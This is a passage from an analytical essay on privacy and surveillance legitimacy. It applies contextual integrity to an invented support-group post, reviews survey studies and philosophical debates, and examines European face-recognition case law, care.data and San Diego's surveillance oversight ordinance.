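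Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider's *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary* sets out a procedure for judging a practice. You identify the setting, describe the flow with the five parameters, and compare it with the norms that apply. If the flow fits the norms, you stop. If it breaks one, there is a prima facie violation, meaning that the practice looks wrong but may be justified. You then evaluate the practice further, as you also do when no norm covers the flow.

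The evaluation has three layers. The first is who gains and who loses, including any shift in power. The second is moral and political values such as liberty and fairness. The third is how the practice affects the purposes of the setting itself. Medicine, for example, exists to make people healthier, which is harder to do if patients fear a leak, because they may lie to their doctors or stay away. But the same purpose can justify breaking the norm of confidentiality, as when a doctor reports an infectious disease to public health officials against the patient's wishes.

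### A support-group post and its three uses

Suppose Marta, a permanent resident of the United States, writes in an open online support group that she has gone five months without opioids and is afraid of relapsing. Other members read her post and encourage her. A company then copies the group's posts to train a language model and keeps the copies. A year later it sells an immigration agency a tool for searching them, and an officer finds Marta's post. Under American immigration law, a noncitizen who has been a drug addict at any time since admission can be deported, so she may have to leave the country.

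| Parameter | Members read it | A company trains on it | An agency searches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Marta, as someone seeking help | Marta, as one of millions of authors | Marta, as a possible deportee |
| Sender | Marta | The platform, through its open pages | The company |
| Recipient | Other members and visitors | The company | An immigration officer |
| Information type | A story of recovery | Sample text | Evidence of addiction |
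| Transmission principle | Mutual support | Automated copying without asking | A sale, without her knowledge |

The wording of the post stays the same throughout. The first flow fits the group's norms, so the analysis stops there. Strangers may also read the post, because the group is open to let people who are frightened in the middle of the night find it.

When the company copies the post, Marta is still its subject but no longer its sender, and every other parameter changes too. Members may never have discussed AI training, so it is unclear whether the company has broken a norm or done something no norm covers. Zimmer (2018), in a guide to the procedure written for researchers, treats both cases as possible violations, so the evaluation has to go ahead.

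The company gains, and Marta loses little if the model can't repeat her story and nobody else reads the copies. But the company didn't ask her or the group's moderators, which counts against it on grounds of autonomy. The group exists to help people recover. Using the posts could serve that purpose well enough to justify breaking the norm if the company builds a free service that demonstrably helps people avoid relapse, removes names and deletes its copies after training. It would be hard to justify in the same way a model that writes advertisements, or an archive that the company keeps in case somebody wants to buy it.

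At the third step, the same words become evidence against Marta. The agency gains an easy way to enforce the law, and she may lose her home, job and family life in the country. A defender of the search can fairly say that Congress made addiction a ground for deportation, so the officer is carrying out a democratic decision. This argument belongs in the second layer and has some weight. But Congress did not decide that officers should look for addicts in the places where they ask for help. Once noncitizens hear about the search, some will stop posting, and they may be the people who most need the group. On this analysis the search is wrong, although American law might well permit it because of how the law treats open posts.

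A different disclosure could be justified. If a member writes that he is going to kill his wife tonight, a moderator who calls the police breaks the group's confidence but may save a life. Most members would probably accept that exception, and it would not discourage anyone from admitting to a relapse.

### Measuring what people expect

Marta's case relies on guesses about what members would accept. Researchers can test such guesses by showing people short invented scenarios and changing one parameter at a time. In large studies of this kind, Nissenbaum and the business ethicist Kirsten Martin have found that people respond to all five parameters.

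In 2018 Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes published a survey of 268 Twitter users. Few had known that researchers could use their public tweets, and most thought researchers should need consent, but their answers depended on who was doing the research, how, and on what subject. Sarah Gilbert, Jessica Vitak and Katie Shilton found a similar pattern among American Facebook users in 2021. The people in these studies did not judge the use of a post only by whether it was public, though the samples were too small to represent everyone who posts.

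AI training seems to be less popular than research. In 2025 noyb commissioned a survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany, and only 7 per cent wanted Meta to use their personal data to train AI. Noyb was fighting Meta's plan at the time, and people are more likely to say no when asked what they want than when asked what they would tolerate. In 2023 the Pew Research Center surveyed about 5,100 American adults. Of those who had heard of AI, 80 per cent expected companies' use of it to lead to personal information being used in ways that people had not originally intended. Many of them may have come to expect uses they disapprove of.

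*Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar, 2025), a Finnish study, shows how tolerant people can be of travel surveillance. Airlines in the EU must give governments passenger records, which software compares with police databases and profiles of suspicious travel. The screening is lawful, but how it works is partly secret. The paper cites an estimate that even a system that is 99.9 per cent accurate would wrongly flag 500,000 passengers a year in the EU.

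The researchers surveyed 1,550 Finnish adults in April 2023, chosen to represent the population. Half answered about air travel and half about ferries. Each read about 200 passengers, of whom the software had wrongly flagged between 1 and 30 and correctly flagged between 0 and 4, then said whether they would put catching criminals or protecting innocent passengers' privacy first. If someone who read about 10 false alarms chose catching criminals, the researchers inferred that the person would accept more than 10, or fewer than 10 if the person chose privacy. Combining the answers statistically, they estimated that people would accept about 26 false alarms per 200 air passengers (12.9 per cent) and 22 per 200 ferry passengers (11.1 per cent).

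Wernick and colleagues calculate that officials across the EU would have to check around 140,000 people a day by hand, which is a lot of suspicion for respondents to accept. The number of real criminals in the story made no detectable difference to their answers, so they seem to have tolerated almost as many false alarms when the software had caught nobody. Some may have been expressing general trust in the police, which is high in Finland, rather than weighing harms against benefits. The question also made them choose between security and privacy, a trade-off that Nissenbaum rejects.

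Respondents may also have assumed that the false alarms would affect other people. Only 2.1 per cent, or about 33 people, said they belonged to an ethnic group that faces discrimination in Finland. The survey is good evidence of perceived legitimacy among Finns in general, but it can hardly show what the people most likely to be stopped would accept.

### The view that public information is fair game

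The Danish philosopher Jesper Ryberg defended street cameras in 2007 by inventing Mrs Aremac, an old woman who spends her days at her window watching the street. She violates nobody's right to privacy, and Ryberg could find no difference between her and a camera that would make the camera a violation. (Her name is "camera" spelt backwards.)

One difference is that her neighbours know her. They can complain to her or ask what she does all day, and what she sees mostly stays on the street. If she kept dated notes on everyone for ten years and sold them to the immigration service, few neighbours would still think her harmless. Ryberg's argument counts against the claim that merely watching a public place violates a right. It is less useful for defending the city's tool, which passes what it records to recipients who were never on the street.

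The American judge Richard Posner argued in 1978 that people often want privacy to hide discreditable facts from those who deal with them, much as a dishonest seller hides the faults in his goods. On this reasoning, Marta has little claim to keep her addiction from officials whose decision depends on it. Some facts should be exposed. A surgeon who drinks before operating, for example, cannot complain when a nurse reports him. But Marta disclosed her addiction only because the group made it safe. If officials routinely used such disclosures, people would make fewer of them, so officials would have less information and more addicts would go untreated.

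### Can drawing a conclusion violate a right?

In 2014 the Samaritans, a suicide-prevention charity in Britain and Ireland, launched an app called Radar. Anyone could sign up to have it scan the public tweets of people they followed and warn them if someone seemed to be in distress. The app did not tell those people or ask for their consent. The charity said that "user privacy is not an issue" because the tweets were public. It withdrew the app for good nine days after launch, following an outcry.

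Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, use the case to argue that people can keep a right to privacy over facts that others infer from what they have published. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson thought that someone who carelessly leaves a picture in view has waived her right that others not look at it. Rumbold and Wilson object that nobody can waive a right by accident. If your neighbours quarrel loudly with the windows open, you can't help hearing them, but you should not stop to catch every word. They extend this to inference with the example of Annabel, an actress who posts her DNA online to promote medical research, not realising that it reveals a rare disorder she wants to keep secret. They argue that a geneticist who works this out and tells the newspapers violates her right to privacy.

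The difficulty is that people draw conclusions about each other all day. You might guess from your sister's remarks at dinner that she has lost her job. Rumbold and Wilson accept that you infringe her right to privacy if you deliberately work this out when you know she wants to hide it, which is a strict standard for family life, though they excuse conclusions you cannot help drawing.

In *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, Mainz (2022) defends the opposite view, which he calls the Inference Principle: if you obtained information legitimately, you can infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. Suppose Smith tells his friend Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis. Tom concludes that Smith's kidneys have failed, which Smith had not realised he was revealing. Mainz argues that if every step was legitimate, the result must be too, and that otherwise merely having a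 thought could violate someone's rights.

Mainz is persuasive about Tom, who could hardly have avoided the thought. But he applies the same principle to a data scientist who trains software on public databases to predict how his neighbour votes. This takes deliberate work, which the scientist could have chosen not to do. Another philosopher, Lauritz Munch, sees no difference that matters for privacy between inferring a fact statistically and discovering it with an X-ray device.

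Even if Mainz is right, his principle offers the city only a limited defense. It protects only inferences from information that someone obtained legitimately, and he concedes that companies may have obtained much of their data illegitimately. A defender of the city would first have to show that buying the resident's clinic record was legitimate, which is the point in dispute. The principle also covers only the inference itself, so an officer who tells the resident's employer about the clinic needs a separate justification.

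### Control and access

Marta's post sat in the company's archive for a year before the officer opened it. Philosophers disagree about whether she lost any privacy during that year. Shmatikov's *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security* quotes the two classic definitions. Charles Fried defines privacy as "the control we have over information about ourselves", while Ruth Gavison defines it as a limit on other people's access to us. By Fried's definition, Marta lost privacy when the company copied her post into an archive she couldn't control, whereas by Gavison's she lost none until someone read it.

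Kevin Macnish, whose example of the unopened diary Königs uses, defends an access account. Posner took a similar view of intelligence gathering in 2005, arguing that a computer cannot invade privacy by sifting data because it is not sentient. This seemed more reassuring when computers mainly picked out keywords for people to read. Software can now classify Marta as an addict and put her on a list, and an officer can have her detained without reading anything she wrote.

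Leonhard Menges tries to defend the control account against the diary example. He argues that the control relevant to privacy is being the right kind of source of one's information whenever it flows to others. The diary's owner keeps her privacy because no information flows from the diary, but Marta loses hers when the officer reads her post, because she did not send it to him. This answers the objection, but it brings the control account closer to its rival and leaves open whether copying a post that nobody reads counts as a flow.

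The dispute affects what to regulate. If only access matters, an agency can keep everything as long as it restricts and logs its searches, but if control matters too, it may have to delete data or never collect it. Nissenbaum treats the subject's control as one of many possible transmission principles. That seems the better approach for Marta, who chose to let strangers read her post but needed them to respect the reason she wrote it.

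### Old norms, missing norms and disputed norms

A theory that starts from established norms may protect bad ones. For a long time, the norm that family matters stay in the family helped violent husbands avoid the police. Nissenbaum favours established norms unless there is good reason to reject them, because she thinks they usually reflect a settled compromise between many interests. She admits that critics may find this naive, since many practices survive because they suit powerful people. Her theory still leaves room to reject bad norms. A neighbour who reports a violent husband breaks the norm of keeping family matters private, but protects his wife and serves the purpose of a family.

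A greater danger is that bad new norms will form. If companies copy everyone's posts for long enough, people will come to expect it. Nissenbaum saw this problem in 1998, so she insisted that a norm must protect something valuable and not just describe current habits. The Finnish results suggest that she was right to worry, because people accepted more false alarms at airports, where they are used to security checks, than on ferries, where they are not.

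Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, thinks that courts would make this worse if they adopted the theory as law. A company can change its product slightly and try again after losing a case, and after winning one it can carry on until its practice becomes the norm by which judges assess the next practice. Individual plaintiffs have no comparable advantage. Although his argument is a prediction and he allows that rival theories may be worse, it is a good reason to turn the theory's conclusions into firm rules, such as a ban on searching support groups for immigration enforcement, instead of asking judges to apply all five parameters in every case.

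New platforms create a different problem, because their users may not have settled on any norms. Nissenbaum has compared a search engine to a library, where readers expect the staff not to disclose what they borrow. Diamantis points out that Google could just as well call its users customers, or an audience that it sells to advertisers. Nissenbaum now thinks that an evaluator can apply the three layers directly, without finding an older practice to compare. That is sensible, but it makes the theory less distinctive, since anyone can ask who gains, who loses and what is fair. She also concedes that her norms do not cover raw data such as mouse clicks and bare GPS coordinates, because they have no evident meaning until someone analyses them. The city bought this kind of data about the resident's phone.

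People who share a setting may also disagree about its norms. Suppose that Marta's group has 100 members and 95 of them are citizens who would not mind an immigration agency searching their posts. A survey would show overwhelming approval, but the search could not get those 95 deported. The critics Nora McDonald and Andrea Forte have warned that analysing norms can overlook vulnerable people in this way. The evaluation can correct for this, since its first layer covers who would lose, and a group that exists to help people recover fails in its purpose if five of its members are too afraid to post. But Nissenbaum gives no formula for weighing five frightened members against 95 who do not mind, and a company or agency that does the weighing itself has an interest in the result.

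## Necessity and proportionality as legal tests

In European human rights law, judges answer a fixed series of questions to do the final weighing that Nissenbaum's theory leaves open. Some lawyers conclude that the difference between legal and legitimate surveillance is a difference between two ideas of law. On this view, the city's tool seems lawful only because American law requires so little of it, and a fuller idea of legality would include most of what critics call legitimacy.

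### Thin and full legality

In 1977 the philosopher Joseph Raz defended a thin account of the rule of law, which requires public, clear and stable rules and independent courts to apply them, but does not require the rules to be good. He accepted that a state practising racial segregation could in principle meet this standard better than a Western democracy. The British judge Tom Bingham rejected that conclusion in *The Rule of Law* (2010), arguing that a state which savagely persecutes part of its population does not observe the rule of law, because the rule of law includes protecting fundamental rights.

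Surveillance that officials call lawful can fail even Raz's thin standard. The secret interpretation behind the NSA's phone-records programme fails it, since nobody can follow or challenge a rule they cannot read. A published rule that allowed far too much would also fail Bingham's standard.

The sufficiency thesis concerns positive law. A follower of Bingham would therefore reject it in the American city, where the agency breaks no rule but may still violate fundamental rights. In Europe the disagreement is narrower, because a treaty has made much of Bingham's standard part of positive law.

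### The four steps

The European Convention on Human Rights binds 46 countries. Article 8 protects private and family life, and Articles 10 and 11 protect expression and assembly. Somebody who complains of surveillance must first show that it interferes with one of these rights. British judges have held that a police officer who merely photographs a person in the street does not interfere with Article 8, but that software which extracts a biometric template from her face does, even if it deletes the template almost at once. The state must then justify the interference in four steps:

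1. **A basis in law.** The rules must be public and clear enough for people to foresee roughly when officials may act, and must guard against arbitrary use. The evidence is the rules themselves: whom officials may target, where, who approves it, and how long they keep the data.
2. **A legitimate aim.** The Convention lists acceptable aims, including national security and preventing crime. The state has to name one and show that it was the real purpose.
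3. **Necessity in a democratic society.** The measure must answer a "pressing social need". The state needs evidence that it works and that something less intrusive would not have worked about as well.
4. **A fair balance.** The benefit must justify the cost to people's rights. Judges need to know how much the measure achieves, how often it goes wrong, and what it does to those it affects.

British courts usually treat necessity and fair balance together as proportionality.

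The city's tool would fail the first step because no published rule restricts whose name an officer may search, though it would easily pass the second. At the third step, the agency would have to show that searching everyone near the mosque solved crimes that a warrant for one suspect's records would not have. The NYPD would have struggled to show this, since its intelligence chief testified that the Demographics Unit had never given him a lead.

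Judges take the steps in order, so if the rules are too vague, judges need not decide whether the surveillance was worthwhile. A government that loses at the first step can therefore often continue the surveillance after writing clearer rules.

### Face recognition in South Wales

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged a South Wales Police pilot that scanned faces in public and compared them with a watchlist. Police had used the cameras near him while he was Christmas shopping in Cardiff in 2017 and protesting outside an arms fair in 2018. He lost in the High Court, but in August 2020 the Court of Appeal allowed his appeal on three of five grounds (Deka Chambers, *Judgment in Bridges*, 2020).

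The judges found that the rules gave individual officers too much discretion. One category on the watchlist was people "where intelligence is required", which could cover almost anybody, and no document set criteria for where the cameras could go. Tomlinson (2020), in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, lists the other two failures: an inadequate data protection assessment and a breach of the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their policies affect different groups.

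The police had never properly checked whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities. Its manufacturer would not disclose the details of its training data, for commercial reasons. The judges held that the police had a duty to find out whether the software was biased, though they did not find that it was. This duty is useful because the people the software misidentifies cannot test it themselves.

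### A protester in the Moscow metro

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a political activist. Police found pictures of his protest on a public Telegram channel. *Glukhin v. Russia*, from the Estonian human rights guide Inimõiguste giid, reports his allegation that police used face recognition to identify him from the pictures and, several days later, to find and arrest him. A Russian court fined him for failing to notify the authorities of his demonstration.

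Glukhin could not prove that the police had used the technology. *European Court of Human Rights*, a notice on the ruling on ecoi.net, reports that the judges inferred it because nothing else explained how officers had identified him so quickly, and Russia did not deny it. The inference matters beyond this case because courts that insist on direct proof will rarely hear challenges to secret surveillance.

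In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights called for detailed rules and strong safeguards, especially for live face recognition. The judges doubted that Russian law met this first requirement, but decided the case on necessity. Glukhin had endangered nobody, so there was no pressing social need to track him down. Cocito (2024), in a paper also titled *Glukhin v. Russia*, observes that the court called face recognition highly intrusive without finding it incompatible with fundamental rights. The case was also easy, so it offers less guidance on using a camera to scan a crowd of shoppers for a rapist.

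### Bulk interception in Britain

In *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021), campaigners and journalists challenged British interception programmes that Snowden had revealed. The signals intelligence agency GCHQ collected communications in bulk from internet cables, filtered them with search terms called selectors, and let analysts read some of the results.

The Strasbourg court accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk to protect national security, and gave governments wide discretion to decide whether it is necessary. It reasoned that the intrusion grows as the process moves from collection to filtering to reading, so safeguards must cover every stage. Britain's safeguards fell short because a minister approved the warrants instead of somebody independent of the government, the applications did not state the categories of selectors, and analysts needed no prior internal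 approval to use selectors linked to a particular person. The court found that Britain had violated the right to privacy and, because journalists' material lacked protection, the right to free expression.

Britain could correct each of these faults while continuing to intercept, and Parliament had already replaced the statute in 2016 with one that requires a judicial commissioner to approve such warrants. Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, who wanted the court to go further, wrote that the judgment opened the gates to an electronic Big Brother in Europe. A defender could answer that the safeguards have a real effect, because an analyst who has to justify each search is less likely to look up his neighbour.

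### London's cameras and the planned statute

In February 2024 police near London Bridge stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, because software had matched him with his brother, who was on a watchlist. The officers doubted the match, but threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, sued the Metropolitan Police (the Met). The Met then rewrote its policy and paid Thompson to settle his claim under the old one. Thompson and Carlo then challenged the new policy.

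On 21 April 2026, in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, the High Court upheld the Met's policy (Holgate and Farbey, 2026). The court held that the policy met the first step because it set out why, where and for whom the police could use the cameras. The police may use them in hotspots for crime or missing persons, to protect infrastructure or public events, or when intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be in a particular place. To find crime hotspots, the Met divides London into hexagons with 200-metre sides and scores each by its recorded crime. Hexagons in roughly the top quarter of their policing area count as hotspots.

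The claimants' mathematician calculated that the police could put cameras in or on the way to hotspots across 85 per cent of London, or 62 per cent counting only roads and paths. The Met said that usable parts of hotspots covered 7.6 per cent. The judges thought the dispute irrelevant, since the size of the area a policy covers doesn't determine whether the policy is clear or arbitrary.

They were right about the first step. How much of London the cameras cover matters much more to necessity and fair balance, but the claimants chose not to argue either and "no more than faintly asserted" discrimination. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, calls this a missed opportunity and reports that Thompson intends to appeal. The judgment therefore does not show that London's use of the cameras is proportionate, though politicians and police may well cite it as if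 it did.

Some of the evidence for that argument already exists. A statistician at Britain's equality regulator counted 130 deployments between September 2024 and May 2025, with about 1.7 million faces scanned. By his figures, the average deployment scanned about 13,000 faces and produced around nine positive identifications. Nine could be a good result if those people were dangerous and hard to find, but a poor one if officers could have arrested them at home.

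The Met has since moved towards fixed cameras. During a six-month pilot in Croydon, in south London, more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). That is about one arrest for every 2,700 people. In June the Met announced plans to install fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. The judges had declined to consider permanent systems because doing so would be speculative.

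The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) adds that crime in the Croydon area fell by 10.5 per cent compared with the previous year. The fall is weak evidence of necessity without a comparison to similar places that had no cameras. It would also help to know how many of the 173 people police would have caught anyway.

In the same announcement, on 4 November 2026, the government promised a specific law under which police could use face recognition only when they believed wanted people could be present, and only proportionately. An independent watchdog could seek an injunction against a force that broke the rules. Bridges's lawyers had asked for a similar link between the place and the people sought, and the courts had held that the Convention did not require it, so Parliament may demand more than the judges did. But "could be present" is a low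 standard, because watchlists average about 15,500 names and one of those people could nearly always be on a busy London street.

The provisions will form part of a Police Reform Bill. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), published on 17 November, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, William Webster, welcomed the plan but was still waiting to see the bill, and asked what the measures of necessity and proportionality would look like. Scotland intends to settle whether police use would be lawful before any deployment, according to Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026), whereas police in England and Wales have built up the practice first.

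### Friedman's American counterpart

The American legal scholar Barry Friedman would require the Scottish order everywhere. In *Lawless Surveillance*, Friedman (2022) argues that police in the United States collect data in bulk, mostly about people they do not suspect of anything, under almost no regulation. Courts usually let police collect data unless a law forbids it. Friedman would reverse this default and bar bulk collection until a legislature authorized it.

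He argues that the Constitution already contains this rule and that courts should enforce it by striking down unauthorised collection. In his account, legislative authorisation would suffice only if the collection could be shown to improve public safety and the scheme included safeguards for the people whose data police collect. Friedman and Citron, in *Indiscriminate Data Surveillance*, apply the same concern to police who acquire personal data through private companies, as the city does.

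If he is right, the city's lawyers were wrong to find no breach, because no legislature ever approved the tool. Congress's silence also now puts the burden on opponents of data purchases. His rule would shift it to agencies, which would have to persuade legislators before they bought anything.

Friedman calls his argument novel, and American courts have not adopted it as a general rule. They do apply a similar rule to surprise inspections of closely regulated businesses such as scrapyards, which are constitutional without a warrant only if a statute limits the inspectors' discretion. A police chief could fairly object that legislatures are slow and that a useful tool might go unused while people are robbed, but legislators can act quickly when police make a good case, and they could authorise a short trial.

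Friedman's rule is stricter than the European one about who must decide. The British courts held that police already had the power to use face recognition under the common law, and the Met wrote the policy that limits its own cameras. Friedman would not accept rules the police had written for themselves. Friedman and Ponomarenko (2015) had earlier argued in *Democratic Policing* that policing needs both public approval and respect for constitutional limits, since a popular measure may still violate people's rights.

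### Where the tests are weak

Judges often defer to governments on security, understandably, because they have less expertise than an intelligence agency and a mistake could get people killed. But if they accept the agency's view that it needs a programme, the third step tests little more than whether the agency can explain itself. Judges have been stricter in ordinary policing. In *S and Marper v United Kingdom* (2008), the Strasbourg court held that police could not indefinitely keep the DNA and fingerprints of people who had not been convicted, and Parliament later restricted the practice. Proportionality can therefore stop a state practice even when the rules are clear.

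Proportionality tests give less weight to harms spread across a group. Bridges lost his proportionality argument because the judges considered the effect on him negligible and thought it carried no more weight because many others had experienced the same. They called this a matter of judgement, not multiplication. Their view has some merit, since most people think that no number of mild headaches is as bad as one murder. But the police count all 173 of their arrests, so it is odd to treat 470,000 scans as one negligible intrusion.

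The reasoning also leaves out harms to a group as a whole, such as a congregation's loss of its Sunday school, which do not show up when a court examines one worshipper's scan. The Met's own policy is better on this point than the Court of Appeal's reasoning, because its guidance to officers is that the more people a deployment affects, the less likely it is to be proportionate.

The Convention binds states, so it mostly does not apply directly to companies. But the Strasbourg court expects states to protect people from intrusion by private parties. In 2017 it ruled against Romania because Romanian courts had not properly protected a man whose employer read his messages. He had to bring that case against Romania, not his employer. Disputes with a company like Clearview are usually decided under data protection law, including its test of legitimate interests.

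New legislation may only authorise what police already do. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) lists "supporting adoption" of new surveillance technologies as an aim of the planned statute, and the government has already paid to triple the number of face recognition vans. Foot (2026), in *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition*, quotes the civil liberties group Liberty asking the Met to pause its use of the technology until there is a law. By the time Parliament votes, the cameras may be so familiar, and the arrests they lead to so well publicised, that few legislators will seriously consider a ban.

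### Could a system pass every step and still be illegitimate?

Suppose the city's tool were changed to meet European legal standards. A statute says who may search it and for which crimes, a judge approves each search, officers log what they find, and independent research shows that it solves serious crimes that other methods do not. A court then finds the balance fair. Most of the earlier objections to the tool would lose their force.

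Whether a fully legal system can still be illegitimate depends on what "fair balance" means. If it means the morally correct balance, a system that wronged people would fail the test, so passing guarantees something close to legitimacy. But this is only because the law's definition now includes the moral question, and nobody can tell whether a system has passed without first answering it. If "fair balance" means the balance that a court has approved, a system can pass and still be illegitimate, because judges can be wrong.

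A court may also apply the test correctly and still overlook a problem. Judges usually examine one system at a time, so the street cameras, the plate readers and the phone records might each be proportionate even though together they leave a person almost no private movement. Judges also consider whether surveillance helps to prevent crime, but take most criminal law as given. If the city uses an accurate tool to enforce a law with cruel penalties, Königs's objection still applies unless somebody successfully challenges that law too.

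The families around the mosque may have a complaint even if the judges weighed their interests correctly, because no step of the test requires the city to get their agreement before it installs the cameras. They can sue once the cameras are up, and a judge will decide how much their losses count.

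## Asking affected communities for permission

The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a part in making it. If the city followed it, the families around the mosque would have a say before the cameras went up. The American political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued in *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000) that a democratic decision is legitimate only if the people it affects were included in discussing and making it. Her reasons were partly practical. Councillors who have never been followed home from prayers may sincerely think a camera is harmless, and they are unlikely to learn otherwise unless they ask people who have.

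To apply the principle, a city needs to know who is affected. The philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that who is affected depends on what is decided, so nobody can settle the list of voters first. He concluded that the principle, taken strictly, gives a say to everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which could be almost everyone in the world. The city has the same problem on a smaller scale, because nobody can identify the people its tool will wrongly flag until it has flagged them, and the tool's data includes drivers who were only passing through. In practice, a city can consult only the people it expects to affect most.

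Having a say is also weaker than being able to refuse. In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), Young proposed that oppressed groups should have a veto over policies that affect them directly, such as land use on American Indian reservations. A veto would let a congregation stop the city's tool even if its testimony at a hearing failed to persuade officials.

### care.data and the social licence

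A social licence is the public's continuing acceptance of an activity, in addition to legal permission for it. The sociologist Everett Hughes wrote in the 1950s about the licence that society gives some professions to do what others may not. The idea later became common in mining, where companies with valid permits could still face protests and costly delays. The public grants a social licence without a formal vote and can withdraw it at any time.

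The best-known case involving personal data is care.data, a programme to copy patient records from English family doctors into a national database every month. Its purposes included planning, research and economic growth. The Health and Social Care Act 2012 gave a national centre the power to collect identifiable records, and doctors' contracts required them to hand over the records unless a patient opted out. *The social licence for research* (Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods, 2015) calls the programme "perfectly lawful".

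The health service sent leaflets to 26.5 million households, according to *Liminality and the Limits of Law in Health Research Regulation*. The leaflets were not addressed to anyone by name and could pass for junk mail. They explained the benefits but not the risks, and did not include an opt-out form. Patients and doctors objected so strongly that the health service suspended the programme in February 2014, within weeks of the campaign's launch. The government closed it in July 2016. By then about 1.2 million people, roughly 2 per cent of patients, had told the national centre not to pass on their records. In 2015 the centre admitted that it had failed to act on about 700,000 such objections.

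Carter and colleagues give three reasons for the failure. The programme gave people few of the signs that normally lead them to trust medical research. It changed the role of family doctors, whom patients expect to keep their information confidential. And people were not sure it served the public good, partly because officials had linked it to economic growth and had not made clear which companies might use the data.

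Although 98 per cent of patients did not opt out of care.data, many had never noticed the leaflet, so their silence is poor evidence of either consent or refusal. The protests may have come from an unusually worried minority. In 2006 the Academy of Medical Sciences argued that the public would accept freer use of medical records than cautious regulators allowed. That may have been true of particular studies, but most of the evidence on patients' attitudes came from people whom researchers had asked to take part in a study. Closing the programme also meant that future patients lost research that might have benefited them.

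Social licence mostly concerns perceived legitimacy, so an operator may gain acceptance through good publicity, the same weakness Beetham found in Weber's account. Carter and colleagues try to avoid this by requiring two-way communication, non-exploitation and service of the public good. They also ask whether reasonable citizens could see the result as defensible even if they disagree with it. Their example of a better approach is Scotland, where researchers and officials worked within existing law, consulted the public, and chose between consent, anonymisation and official authorisation according to each project's risk.

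### A surveillance ordinance, step by step

Some American cities have turned asking into a legal procedure. In 2016 civil liberties groups began a campaign for local laws known as CCOPS, for Community Control Over Police Surveillance. By 2021, 25 places had passed some version, according to *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026). San Diego's version is called the TRUST Ordinance, and San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *A Guide for Complying with the TRUST Ordinance* (2026) sets out its steps:

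1. City departments list the surveillance technology they already have. The privacy board, a panel of volunteers, ranks the items by their potential impact.
2. For each tool, the department drafts a policy on who may use it, for what, and how long the data may be kept. It holds at least one public meeting in every council district where it will use the tool.
3. The department writes an impact report on the tool's cost, the alternatives, other cities' experience and any disproportionate effect on marginalised groups. The report includes residents' comments.
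4. The board has 90 days to recommend the tool, propose changes or object. If it does nothing, the department may go to the council anyway.
5. The council votes. It may approve the tool only if the benefits outweigh the costs, civil rights and liberties will be safe, and no effective alternative would cost less and intrude less.
6. Each year the department reports how it used the tool, who received the data, what people complained about and what internal audits found. The council then decides whether the use may continue.

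The fifth step closely resembles the European proportionality test, but elected councillors apply it before the city buys anything, whereas judges usually apply theirs after someone has sued. The earlier steps are weaker than they look. The police write the report on their own tool. Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* (2026) explains that they also typically hold one central meeting instead of meeting residents in each district, and broadcast it to other sites, each with an officer to answer questions.

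### San Diego's streetlights

San Diego wrote these rules because of its streetlights. In 2016 the city agreed to spend $30 million on lights with sensors to measure traffic and find empty parking spaces. The police did not realise for more than a year that about 3,000 of them contained cameras, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article that the immigrant rights group PANA reposted. Officers began using the footage in 2018 to investigate serious crimes, including a fatal shooting at a restaurant. The footage also helped convict a sheriff's deputy who had shot a fleeing man.

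*Majority of City Council Approves Police Surveillance Tools* (2023), from the local blog OB Rag, reports that police used the cameras 35 times to look for evidence against demonstrators during the protests after George Floyd's murder in 2020. The Belfer Center's *Whose Streets?* notes that the city had published its policy on sharing footage with the police, but residents had not expected the city to watch protesters. The mayor ordered the cameras turned off, but they stayed on because they shared a power supply with the lights, although the city said it could no longer get the data. In November 2020 the council voted unanimously for an oversight ordinance, which it finally adopted in August 2022.

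The first tools to go through the new procedure were 500 streetlight cameras with licence plate readers made by Flock, whose network a federal judge later compared to a dragnet. In June 2023 the privacy board recommended that the council reject them. The vote was unanimous, but two members who had written in favour of the proposal were absent, according to OB Rag's *San Diego's Privacy Board Recommends City Reject SDPD Purchase of Smart Streetlights* (2023). In August the council approved the cameras by 7 votes to 2 and the plate readers by 6 to 3.

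The council was also loosening the ordinance. StateScoop reported that city departments had about 300 technologies to review, and that the board had not finished reviewing any as the one-year deadline approached. The council extended the deadline to September 2026. In January 2024 it voted 6–2 to exempt whole categories of technology. According to Axios (2024), the majority complained that the ordinance covered harmless things such as key cards for city staff.

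The complaint about key cards was reasonable, but the exemptions in San Diego City Council's *Ordinance Number O-21762* (2024) go much further. They cover security cameras on city property, databases that other government agencies control, city staff working on federal task forces, and software that police use to analyse data from approved or exempt technology. Analysis turns separate records into a profile. San Diego could debate a camera in public for months and later, without another vote, add software that links its footage to other files.

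In December 2025 the San Diego City Council considered 54 police policies on surveillance technology and approved them all, 52 unanimously. KPBS's *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology* (2025) reported that the plate readers passed by 5 votes to 3 after nearly six hours of comment and debate. Most speakers opposed them, many because they feared that immigration agents would get the data. The police replied that the readers made up for some of their shortage of officers and that state law already forbade sharing the data with federal agencies. According to Times of San Diego, Councilmember Raul Campillo argued that the policy protected people's data better than they protected it themselves on their phones.

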